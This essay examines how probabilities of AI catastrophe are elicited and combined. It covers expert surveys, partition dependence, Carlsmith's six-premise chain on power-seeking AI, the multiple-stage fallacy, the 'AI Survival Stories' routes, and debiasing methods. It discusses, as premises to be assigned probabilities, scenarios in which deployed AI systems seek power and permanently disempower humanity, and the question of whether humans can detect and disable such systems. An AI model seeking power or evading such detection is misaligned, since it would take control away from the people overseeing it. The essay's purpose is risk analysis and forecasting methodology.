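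The outcomes also differ between surveys. More than 270 experts surveyed for the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10 percent without further safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Catastrophic harm was defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so this estimate is very different from a 10 percent chance of extinction.

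In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts on AI forecasting for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers narrower risks, some of them under different assumptions about AI progress. For example, experts gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Comparing such a forecast with one that makes no assumption shows how much experts think the risk depends on AI progress, but not how their estimates would change if the survey divided the same risk into more or fewer items.

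The answers to another of the panel's questions are easy to misread. The experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as if it were the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

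Among the surveys described here, the AI Impacts questions about extinction come closest to a direct test, because the researchers randomly assigned the wording. But they varied the event and kept the number of categories the same. To test partition dependence, a survey would have to ask all respondents about the same AI catastrophe and show a randomly chosen half of them a longer list of causes.

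Such a test would need many people because their answers vary widely. In the 2023 survey, the standard deviation for the general question was 23 percentage points. With that much variation, a researcher would need roughly 920 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two means, which is about the size of the gap in the AI Impacts pair. The 2023 survey was large enough for this. With a panel of 270 experts split in half, a researcher could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.

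## Estimates of AI catastrophe built from steps or from routes to survival

An analyst can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by answering several smaller questions and combining the answers. She might list routes to disaster, such as a virus designed with AI or a war started by AI, and add their probabilities, subtracting the overlap if routes can happen together. She might instead describe a chain of steps that must all occur, and multiply their probabilities. Or she might list routes to survival and multiply their probabilities of failure, since a catastrophe requires every route to fail.

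The choice between listing steps to catastrophe and listing routes to survival matters a great deal if people give similar probabilities whatever the items are. Suppose someone gives the same probability to each of six independent items.

| What the six items are | Probability of catastrophe if each item gets 50% | Probability of catastrophe if each item gets 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes to disaster, any one of which is enough | 98.4% | 46.9% |
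| Steps to disaster, which must all occur | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| Routes to survival, any one of which is enough | 1.6% | 53.1% |

Someone who doubts every specific claim about the future, and so gives each one a 10 percent chance, will conclude from the second list that catastrophe is almost impossible and from the third that it is more likely than not.

Longer lists also push estimates in opposite directions, depending on whether the items are alternative routes or required steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes makes the total much too large. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1 percent chance and a respondent gives each 3 percent, her total is 30 percent instead of 10. In a chain of required steps, slightly underestimating the probability of each of many steps makes the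 product far too small.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of how power works (65 percent).
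2. There are strong incentives to build these systems (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40 percent).
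6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95 percent).

Each number after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. As premises are added, the probability falls from 65 percent to 52, 21, 14, 5.4 and finally 5.1 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit the premises. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

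He also worried that the number of premises might affect the answer, so he wrote a shorter version with three. He gave 65 percent to the systems being feasible, 35 percent to the difficulty of making them safe, and 20 percent to deployed systems causing a catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This agrees well with the longer version, but he had deliberately made the two consistent and was already used to thinking in six premises, so someone starting fresh might not give the same answer to both.

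### The same premises, different answers

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. The table shows some of the answers in percent, along with the product calculated from the six probabilities in each row.

| Respondent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
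| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

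Modest disagreements about individual premises can multiply into a large disagreement about the total. None of Lifland's probabilities is more than double Carlsmith's, but his total is about six times as high. Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because he gave two premises probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 percent. His answers also show that a list of six premises doesn't force anyone to choose probabilities near the middle of the range.

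Kokotajlo's stated total is well above the product of his probabilities for the six premises. The totals didn't have to come from multiplying, and he had doubts about long chains, so he may have trusted his overall judgment more. He may also have been counting catastrophes that don't satisfy all the premises.

The superforecasters' stated total is about five times the product of their medians. As with the sums of medians in the forecasting tournament, this doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products.

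In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 percent. This two-step estimate allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and uses a different definition of the AI involved, so we can't tell from the gap between 1 and 2.4 percent how much the extra steps mattered.

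Anyone combining several experts' answers also has to decide whether to do so before or after multiplying. Nine of the reviewers gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each reviewer's numbers and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 percent. Averaging the nine answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent. The second figure is lower because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about the others, and averaging each premise separately loses this pattern.

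The median of the nine products is 3.5 percent. Their geometric mean is 1.2 percent, or 4.7 percent without Thorstad. The total can therefore differ by a factor of nine depending only on how an analyst combines the nine reviewers' answers.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people who break an event into many stages usually end up with a probability that is far too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, quoted in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each 50 percent, for an overall chance of 1.6 percent. After Trump had passed four of them, the two remaining stages implied a 25 percent chance, but prediction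 markets gave him 74 percent.

Silver's miss on Trump is weak evidence that multiplying a long chain of probabilities is a biased method, because people remember the unlikely candidate who won and forget the many whose losses the method would have predicted. It does illustrate how a chain can go wrong. According to the passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Silver probably judged the later stages using his original view of the race, without considering how much he would have learned from Trump's earlier wins.

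The reply to Yudkowsky is that multiplication is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. For three steps, probability theory says:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is true however many steps there are, and whether or not they are related. An invented example shows what happens if a forecaster forgets to estimate each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each of six steps has a 90 percent chance in a dangerous world and a 10 percent chance in a safe one. Before anything happens, every step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6 percent.

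But if the first step occurs, the world is probably dangerous, so the second step's probability rises to 82 percent. The later steps then have probabilities of about 89, 90, 90 and 90 percent. The correct product is about 27 percent, 17 times the careless answer. The error came entirely from treating the steps as unrelated, not from breaking the event into six steps.

Carlsmith does assume the earlier premises when he estimates each later one, so he hasn't made this mistake in its simplest form. But Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith didn't update enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that if the first few steps of a story told in advance come true, whoever told it probably understood something about what was coming, and the later steps should become much more likely.

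Carlsmith agreed in a reply published with the comments, but added that some premises are only weakly related. How soon powerful AI arrives, for example, is weak evidence of how hard it is to make safe. He was more sympathetic to a stronger link between the fourth and fifth premises, because an AI system able to cause a trillion dollars of damage might also be able to disempower everyone. Raising the fifth premise from 40 to 60 percent would raise his total from 5.1 to 7.7 percent.

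A forecaster might also understand the conditions perfectly but be reluctant to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk. They know that events given a 90 percent chance often happen less frequently than that, so they avoid saying 90. Someone who never goes above 90 percent can't give a six-step chain more than 53 percent, even if she thinks every step is certain. A comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the same point with a cap of 99 percent. Ten extra steps that almost nobody doubts, such as the universe not ending first, would still reduce the total by about a tenth.

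Soares tested the effect on himself. He gave the three premises of the shorter argument 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. He guessed that the six-premise version would come out lower, and it did, at 69 percent. This isn't much evidence, because he was one person making quick estimates to the nearest five points, and he expected the result he got. The drop is also small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith, who got about 5 percent from both versions.

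Soares also notes that assigning about 50 percent to each premise gives 12.5 percent with three premises and 1.6 percent with six, and that Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two. He worries that the structure of the argument therefore produced most of the result. The reviewers' totals count against this, since they ranged from far below 1 percent to well above 50 percent for the same six premises.

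### How much a pull toward 50 percent would matter

The linear formula for partition dependence allows a rough check on Soares's worry. Each premise is a yes-or-no question, so an equal share is 50 percent. Carlsmith gave his last premise 95 percent, which the formula rules out for anyone who puts a weight of more than 10 percent on equal shares. If he put a weight of 10 percent on equal shares for every premise, the total based on his evidence alone would be 5.6 percent instead of 5.1.

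He might have leaned toward 50 percent more on the premises he was less sure about. But even if 50 percent had a weight of 20 percent in his estimates for the first five premises, and none in the last, correcting for it would give an overall probability of only 5.5 percent. The effect is small because the correction lowers the two estimates that were below 50 percent and raises the other three, so the changes nearly cancel. If his overall estimate is far too low, the more likely reason is that he didn't update enough from one premise to the next, or that he was wrong about AI.

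A pull toward 50 percent raises the estimate for a very unlikely chain. If each of six steps has a 10 percent chance given the ones before, the whole chain has a probability of one in a million. If a judge gives 20 percent weight to equal shares, the estimate for each step rises to 18 percent and the estimate for the chain rises to about 34 in a million. The multiple-stage objection is therefore strongest when the event is fairly likely. When the true probability is well below 1 percent, reluctance to give extreme probabilities can just as easily make the estimate too high.

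### Deciding which side gets the chain

Some events do require many unlikely things to happen. Carlsmith gave Soares the example of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Breaking that event into steps shows how unlikely it is. He thinks a good argument has about as many steps as there are separate sources of doubt, and that a factor driving several steps should be a premise itself. In Trump's case, that factor might be whether he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith considers three premises close to the minimum: powerful systems have to exist, making them safe has to be hard, and people have to fail.

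Soares's deeper complaint is that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on a chain but not survival. Carlsmith had also written his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways things could go well, and found a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. But any one item on that list is enough for survival. To show what a chain for survival looks like, Soares supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. (These weren't his own estimates.)

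Carlsmith replied that the weak point of this chain is the claim that humanity needs all three. If humanity would still have a 20 percent chance of surviving with any of them missing, the probability of survival is 38 percent, even though none of the three estimates has changed. The same problem can affect a chain that leads to disaster, but Carlsmith thinks few catastrophes from power-seeking AI would avoid his premises, because almost any such scenario includes most of them.

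### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build their whole estimate from routes to survival. They argue that AI will destroy humanity unless at least one of four things happens:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
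- People can reliably detect and disable any AI system that intends to destroy humanity.

They compare these to four coins tossed in order. If the first lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity tosses the next. Each coin may be biased, and each probability assumes that the earlier coins landed tails.

| Chance of each route succeeding, in the order listed | Probability that all four fail |
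| --- | --- |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each of the four routes to survival a probability between 5 and 25 percent. They put that person's probability of destruction between about 24 and 81 percent, but the lower figure should be about 32 percent. If each route has a 75 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.75⁴, or 31.6 percent.

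Middling answers to a list of survival stories produce a low estimate of risk. If someone gives each of four stories a 50 percent chance, the chance of destruction is 6.25 percent. With six stories it is 1.6 percent, the same as for Silver's stages. To reach 66 percent with four stories, she has to give each one only 10 percent. If her evidence supports 10 percent but she leans toward 50 percent with a weight of 20 percent, she will give each story 18 percent and arrive at a 45 percent chance of destruction. The pull toward the middle lowers her estimate of the risk, as it would for a likely disaster in Carlsmith's chain.

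Doubt about specific stories lowers the estimate built from Carlsmith's six premises but raises the one built from the four survival stories. Someone who finds every detailed claim about the future implausible, and gives each one 10 percent, would give the six premises a combined probability of one in a million, but would use the survival stories to give humanity a 66 percent chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues openly want to shift the burden of proof. They point out that stories of destruction look speculative when examined one at a time, and they want people to examine stories of survival in the same way.

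That is a fair test of someone who rejects Carlsmith's argument as speculation but hasn't asked how humanity would survive. But it doesn't show that 10 percent is the right number for each route to survival. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt all four routes. For example, a ban would need rivals to cooperate when each would gain from breaking it, and even a small risk of losing control could build up over thousands of years. From these arguments, they claim only that the risk is at least about 5 percent. If the first two routes have a combined chance of 80 percent, the other two would need a combined chance of more than 75 percent to keep the risk below 5 percent.

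The list could also leave out some routes to survival. Cappelen and colleagues mention that powerful AI systems might hold one another in check, or that humans might merge with AI, but they treat these as special cases of the four main stories. They leave it to the reader to add a separate category for "other survival stories." A reader who gave each of the four stories 10 percent would put the probability of destruction at 66 percent. Adding a fifth category at 20 percent would lower it to 52 percent. Omitting a route to survival therefore makes the risk look too high, the opposite of what happens when a list of dangers omits a route to disaster.

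Their result also isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They consider the next few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. Carlsmith's estimate stops in 2070 and covers only AI systems that seek power. Someone could consistently accept 5 percent for his question and a much higher figure for theirs.

### What experiments have tested

Support theory suggests that Carlsmith's chain could also mislead people by making the risk look too high. Each premise names a specific event, while its opposite packs together many ways the event might not happen. If packing halved the support for each opposite, the odds of every premise would double. Someone whose evidence supported Carlsmith's 5.1 percent would then answer 17.6 percent.

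This argument is an analogy, and there are good reasons to doubt an effect that large. In many experiments, including those with the options traders and attorneys, people's judgments of an event and its opposite added up to about 100 percent. Carlsmith also discusses how most of his premises could fail, which should restore some of the lost support. The argument about a pull toward 50 percent is also an analogy, because it applies a formula from experiments on single questions to a chain.

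In the conjunction experiment in Istanbul, participants gave a higher probability to a break in US–Soviet relations together with an invasion of Poland than to the break alone. They judged the combined event as a whole, since multiplying the probabilities of its parts could not have produced a higher estimate. So even if estimates built from steps are biased, that isn't a reason to trust a direct estimate more, because a direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith makes the same point in defense of his method.

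In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested how people act when probabilities multiply. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three independent risks, aiming to maximize humanity's chance of surviving all three. Participants knew the chance of surviving each risk and how much the money would help.

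Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one disaster and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 percent instead of 3.2 percent. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern persisted in later experiments that emphasized the chances of survival.

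The tendency to spread money evenly resembles the pull toward equal shares, and Elga and colleagues connect their result to research on partition priming. But the participants were allocating money and already had all the probabilities. The experiment shows that people have trouble using multiplied probabilities. It doesn't show whether they would have judged the probabilities themselves too high or too low.

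The same difficulty could affect decisions based on Carlsmith's premises. Lowering the probability of the fifth premise from 40 to 30 percent would reduce the total risk by a quarter, while lowering that of the last premise from 95 to 85 percent would reduce it by only about a tenth. A funder who looked only at the size of each cut in percentage points would miss that difference, even if every probability in the chain were correct.

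A researcher could test whether longer chains lower people's estimates by randomly assigning forecasters to judge the same event as one question, three steps or six. By using many events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, such as whether a particular law will pass, the researcher could also check which version's estimates came closest to how often the events happened. The reviews of Carlsmith's report can't be used to answer either question, because nearly all the reviewers judged the same six premises and the outcome won't be known until 2070 unless the catastrophe happens sooner.

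## Elicitation designs that reduce dependence on the partition

Psychologists and decision analysts have proposed several remedies for unpacking effects and partition dependence. Some change the questions, and others correct the answers afterwards. Researchers have tried them mostly on topics such as elections, general knowledge and coin tosses, so they have had little testing on events with probabilities near 1 percent.

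### Asking for the whole as well as the parts

The easiest remedy is to ask for the probability of the whole event as well as its parts. An analyst who asks about five causes of a disaster, for example, also asks how likely the disaster is from any cause. If a forecaster gives 2 percent for the disaster and 1 percent for each of five causes that can't occur together, her estimates conflict because the causes add up to 5 percent. She can then reconsider her answers before anyone uses them.

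In the lost-hunter study, this check would have exposed a large conflict, because the planners' estimates for the five routes summed to nearly four times their single estimate. The planners hardly changed the single estimate when Hill asked for it again, but perhaps only because they stuck to their first answer.

When the parts cover every possibility, the analyst can also tell people that their answers must total 100 percent. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, cites a 1974 experiment by Teigen in which totals tended to exceed 100 percent without this instruction. Suleymanov suggests that people who don't get the instruction judge each category separately, as a choice between that category and everything else. The instruction fixes the total, but the shares still depend on the list of categories, as they did in the fault-tree study.

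Asking a language model for related probabilities together doesn't reliably reduce bias in its answers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compared asking for four probabilities in separate requests with asking for all four in a single reply. The four were the probabilities of each of two events, of both occurring and of at least one occurring.

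### Describing the alternative as fully as the event

If a question describes how a disaster could happen, the analyst can add similar detail about how it could fail to happen. Under support theory, this restores support that the alternative lost by being packed into a phrase such as "no disaster".

The support lost by packing the alternative matters most when the event is unlikely. Suppose the evidence gives a disaster a support of 1 and its absence a support of 99, but packing halves the 99. The judged probability of the disaster is then 1/50.5, or about 2 percent, instead of 1 percent. Unpacking the alternative completely would bring it back to 1 percent.

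The hospital doctors gave lower estimates for gastroenteritis on the longer list, which confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't show whether the correction was the right size.

The layout of the form can undo the benefit. If the form has five lines for the disaster and five for its absence, splitting the probability equally across the lines still gives the disaster 50 percent, as on a two-line form. An analyst can avoid adding lines by describing the alternatives in a paragraph and then asking for one number. The examples also have to be convincing, because weak examples can lower the judged probability of whatever they illustrate. A list of implausible reasons for survival could make the disaster look more likely.

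### Giving different groups different partitions

To detect partition dependence, the analyst randomly assigns people to forms that divide the same possibilities differently and looks for a gap between the groups' answers, because one person's answers to one form can't reveal the effect. The experiments on Sunday's weather and K.T.'s job application used this design. Ding and Feldman's inconclusive IBM result shows that even 603 people can be too few when the effect is small.

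Averaging the two groups doesn't remove the bias if the forms pull their answers in the same direction. Suppose one group sees two categories, the event and its opposite, and gives the event an average of 10.8 percent. A second group sees five, the event and four alternatives, and gives it 4.8 percent. The average is 7.8 percent, but under the linear formula these answers imply that the evidence supports only 1 percent. In percentage points, the formula gives:

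- Two categories: 10.8 = λS + 50(1 − λ)
- Five categories: 4.8 = λS + 20(1 − λ)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 6 = 30(1 − λ), so 1 − λ is 0.2 and λ is 0.8. Equal shares therefore contributed 10 of the first group's 10.8 points. The remaining 0.8 points equal λS, and dividing by λ gives S = 1 percent.

The correction is exact when the answers are exact, but the table shows what happens when one of them changes slightly.

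| Answer with two categories | Answer with five categories | Implied λ | Recovered probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.8% | 4.8% | 0.83 | 1.76% |
| 10.8% | 4.8% | 0.80 | 1.00% |
| 11.8% | 4.8% | 0.77 | 0.17% |
| 12.0% | 4.8% | 0.76 | 0% |
| 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.83 | 2.96% |

Raising the first answer by one point cuts the recovered probability to about a sixth of its value, and any first answer above 12 percent makes it negative. The correction is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts 10 points from 10.8, so a one-point error exceeds the 0.8 points that remain. The same error would barely change an estimate near 40 percent.

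Larger samples make the estimate more precise, but only slowly. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the analyst needs about 7,700 people per group to get a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percent. With the standard deviation of 23 points in the AI Impacts survey, she would need about 40,000 per group.

She would also need to know which formula is right, and she can't tell from two groups because either formula can fit two answers perfectly. Under the odds formula, the original answers of 10.8 and 4.8 percent imply a λ of about 0.37 and a recovered probability of 0.32 percent. The longer form also unpacks the alternative, so some of the gap between the two answers may come from restored support, and neither formula separates that from the bias toward equal shares.

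### Interior additivity

A constant that inflates every answer disappears when the analyst subtracts one answer from another. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, base a correction on a property of this kind. Its logic follows from the linear formula when every question asks about one event against its opposite, so that n is always 2. Let A and B be events that can't both happen and that leave some other possibility open:

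- P(A) = λS(A) + (1 − λ)/2
- P(B) = λS(B) + (1 − λ)/2
- P(A or B) = λ(S(A) + S(B)) + (1 − λ)/2

The first two answers include the constant twice and the third includes it once, so the parts sum to more than the whole. Subtracting the second from the third gives:

P(A or B) − P(B) = λS(A)

The constant cancels out, and the result is the same whichever event is used as B. This property is called interior additivity. It holds only for judgments strictly between 0 and 100 percent, because people give impossible events 0 and certain events 100 percent, with no pull toward one half.

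The options traders' answers fit this algebra well. If people judge n categories one at a time, and the categories cover every possible outcome, their answers should total λ + n(1 − λ)/2. With two categories, the total is 100 percent whatever λ is. With four, it is 150 percent if λ is 0.5. The traders' totals were about 98 and 150 percent.

To see the correction at work, suppose a farmer's evidence gives 20 percent to less than 100 mm of rain, 50 percent to between 100 and 200 mm, and 30 percent to more than 200 mm. If λ is 0.8, he answers 26, 50 and 34 percent when asked about each range on its own, a total of 110. Asked about wider ranges, he gives 66 percent to "less than 200 mm" and 74 percent to "more than 100 mm". Subtraction gives:

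- Less than 100 mm: 66 − 50 = 16
- Between 100 and 200 mm: 66 − 26 = 40
- More than 200 mm: 74 − 50 = 24

The three differences total 80 percent, which is λ. Dividing each by 0.8 recovers 20, 50 and 30 percent.

Clemen and Ulu present experimental evidence for their model and what they call preliminary evidence that the method reduces partition dependence.

This method is awkward to use for a catastrophe because catastrophes usually lie at the end of a scale, such as the number of deaths from a disaster. The answer to a direct question about the worst range includes the whole constant. To cancel the constant, the analyst has to ask about the catastrophe combined with another range, such as "fewer than a thousand deaths or more than a billion", and subtract the answer for "fewer than a thousand".

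Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1 percent for the catastrophe and 30 percent for the other event. With λ = 0.8, the linear formula predicts answers of 34.8 percent for the combination and 34 percent for the other event alone. The odds formula predicts 34.5 and 33.7 percent. Both differences are about 0.8 points, so the result depends much less on the choice of formula than it did with the two groups. But the method now depends on that small difference, and someone who rounds to the nearest 5 percent would answer 35 percent both times, giving an estimate of zero for the catastrophe.

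### Estimating the bias from many answers

With more questions, an analyst can estimate several biases at once. Prava and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model both the bias toward giving each category an equal share of the probability and the influence of earlier answers. In their model, a stated probability is a weighted average of the person's underlying probability, an equal share and two anchors from previous questions.

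The first anchor is the last answer, which people may repeat with small changes. The second is the answer that the earlier ones logically imply. A farmer who has given 26 percent to "less than 100 mm" and 66 percent to "less than 200 mm" can work out that the range in between should get 40 percent. His answers are then consistent, although he may not have considered how likely that range is.

The simple correction can fail when the same people answer both the two-category and the five-category question from the example above, because their first answer can influence their second. Suppose they answer the two-category question first, and that answer gets 30 percent of the weight in their second. They then answer the five-category question with 0.7 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 10.8 = 6.6 percent instead of 4.8 percent. The smaller gap between the two answers makes them look less biased, so the correction gives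 4.4 percent instead of 1 percent. Asking each question of a separate group avoids this problem.

Prava and colleagues applied their model to two data sets and found that the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page could affect the biases. According to the project report on Grantome, the researchers asked about several differently defined ranges and estimated the weights by least squares, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. They found partition dependence and carryover for most questions and most people. Better ordering and layout reduced the biases but didn't remove them.

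A model like this needs enough answers to estimate each weight and assumes that the weights stay the same across questions. Suleymanov's results cast doubt on that assumption. In his model, a person balances accuracy against a wish to stay noncommittal. She raises her underlying probability for each category to the power λ, then rescales the results to total 100 percent. When the alternatives are equally likely, this reduces to the odds formula.

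He applied the model to an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues (2017), in which 308 Berkeley students judged how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The best single value of λ was about 0.69, but the best-fitting value depended heavily on how the question divided the outcomes.

| Categories in the question | Best-fitting λ |
| --- | --- |
| Each number of heads from 0 to 10 | 0.82 |
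| 0–3, 4, 5, 6 and 7–10 heads | 2.17 |
| 0–4, 5 and 6–10 heads | 0.05 |
| Eleven separate questions, each about one number against all others | 0.70 |

The students gave almost equal shares when there were three categories, but their answers were more extreme than the true probabilities when there were five. If an analyst used the λ from the two-way questions to correct the three-way answers, the estimate for five heads would still be about 33 percent, although the true probability is 24.6 percent. Suleymanov suggests that people's confidence varies with the events a form asks about. Part of the variation arises because he assumed that students knew the true probabilities. When he instead recovered their beliefs from the two-way questions, estimated confidence fell from 2.17 to 1.39 with five categories, but rose only from 0.05 to 0.09 with three.

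He recovered those beliefs by choosing the λ that made the eleven corrected answers total 100 percent. This technique is useful because it needs only a full set of two-way questions, not a second partition. The experiment also covers some very rare outcomes, such as no heads, which has a chance of about 0.1 percent. Even after the correction, the students' estimates for extreme outcomes were too high. Suleymanov attributes this to a separate, well-documented bias. But the high estimates could also mean that the pull toward one half includes a fixed number of percentage points, as in the linear formula, which his model would miss.

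### Moving answers to the nearest consistent set

Without assuming why a forecaster's answers conflict, an analyst can also replace them with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability, measuring distance by the squared differences. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, explain that this set is unique when the rules involve only addition and subtraction, and that using it improves accuracy. This is because whatever actually happens also obeys the rules, so moving to the closest set that does can't increase the total squared error, though individual answers can get worse.

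The forecaster who gave 2 percent to a disaster and 1 percent to each of its five causes left a gap of 3 points between the disaster and the sum of its causes. The method spreads this gap evenly over her six answers, which lowers each cause to 0.5 percent and raises the disaster to 2.5 percent. If she had given 0.5 percent to each of ten causes, the gap would be the same, but the method would spread it over eleven answers and raise the disaster only to 2.27 percent. The adjusted total still depends on how finely the analyst divided the causes.

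The method can also reduce small probabilities to zero, because it adjusts answers by percentage points rather than in proportion to their size. Suppose a forecaster assigns 0.2 percent to one cause, 3 percent to another, and 2 percent to the two combined. The nearest consistent set is 0, 2.5 and 2.5 percent, which gives zero probability to a cause she considered unlikely but possible.

The main limitation of this method is that it can't detect partition dependence on a single form. If the answers already total 100 percent, it leaves them unchanged, however many lines the form has. It does suit long questionnaires where people skip items, a problem that *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) addresses.

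### Giving consistent judges more weight

The distance an analyst has to move a person's answers to make them coherent also measures how inconsistent that person was. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) used this distance to give consistent people more weight in a group average. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) applied weights to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting improved accuracy compared with adjustment alone.

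Collins and colleagues reanalyzed two experiments by Karvetski and colleagues with 58 students. For each of 60 topics, the students judged four related statements, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. In simulated groups of 100 drawn from the students, the best of many versions of weighting by consistency reduced the average error by 21.4 percent compared with equal weights.

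The gain was larger when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know the answer stay consistent anyway, while people who are guessing forget what they said earlier. When the statements appear together, anyone can make the numbers add up, so consistency is a weaker sign of knowledge. Even with statements far apart, a person's consistency on other topics only weakly predicted her accuracy on the topic in question.

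The weights work badly for rare events. One common formula is e^(−βd), where d is the distance, written as a proportion, and β sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. Suppose one forecaster gives two exclusive events 40 and 35 percent and their combination 70, and another gives them 0.3 percent each and their combination 0.1. With β at 10, the first gets a weight of 0.75 and the second gets 0.97, although the second forecaster's probabilities for the two events sum to six times the one she gave their combination. Someone who answers zero to everything is consistent and gets the maximum weight of 1. Several participants in the existential risk tournament answered zero to questions about extinction, so this method could give them more influence than people who tried to distinguish between small probabilities.

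*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan et al., 2019) combined these methods with questions about relative likelihood, which earlier work had found advantageous. Such questions may suit rare events. A forecaster who can't say whether deliberate misuse of AI has a 0.3 or a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe may still judge it three times as likely to cause one as a war started by AI.

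### Training, warnings and rewards

Many analysts train experts before asking them for probabilities. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes a typical session with one expert. The facilitator explained what a probability is, discussed how shortcuts such as anchoring can distort judgment, and gave him three practice questions, including one about the rent of one-bedroom homes in Sheffield. The paper describes good practice but doesn't compare trained with untrained experts. Practice questions like these also don't prepare anyone to tell a probability of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

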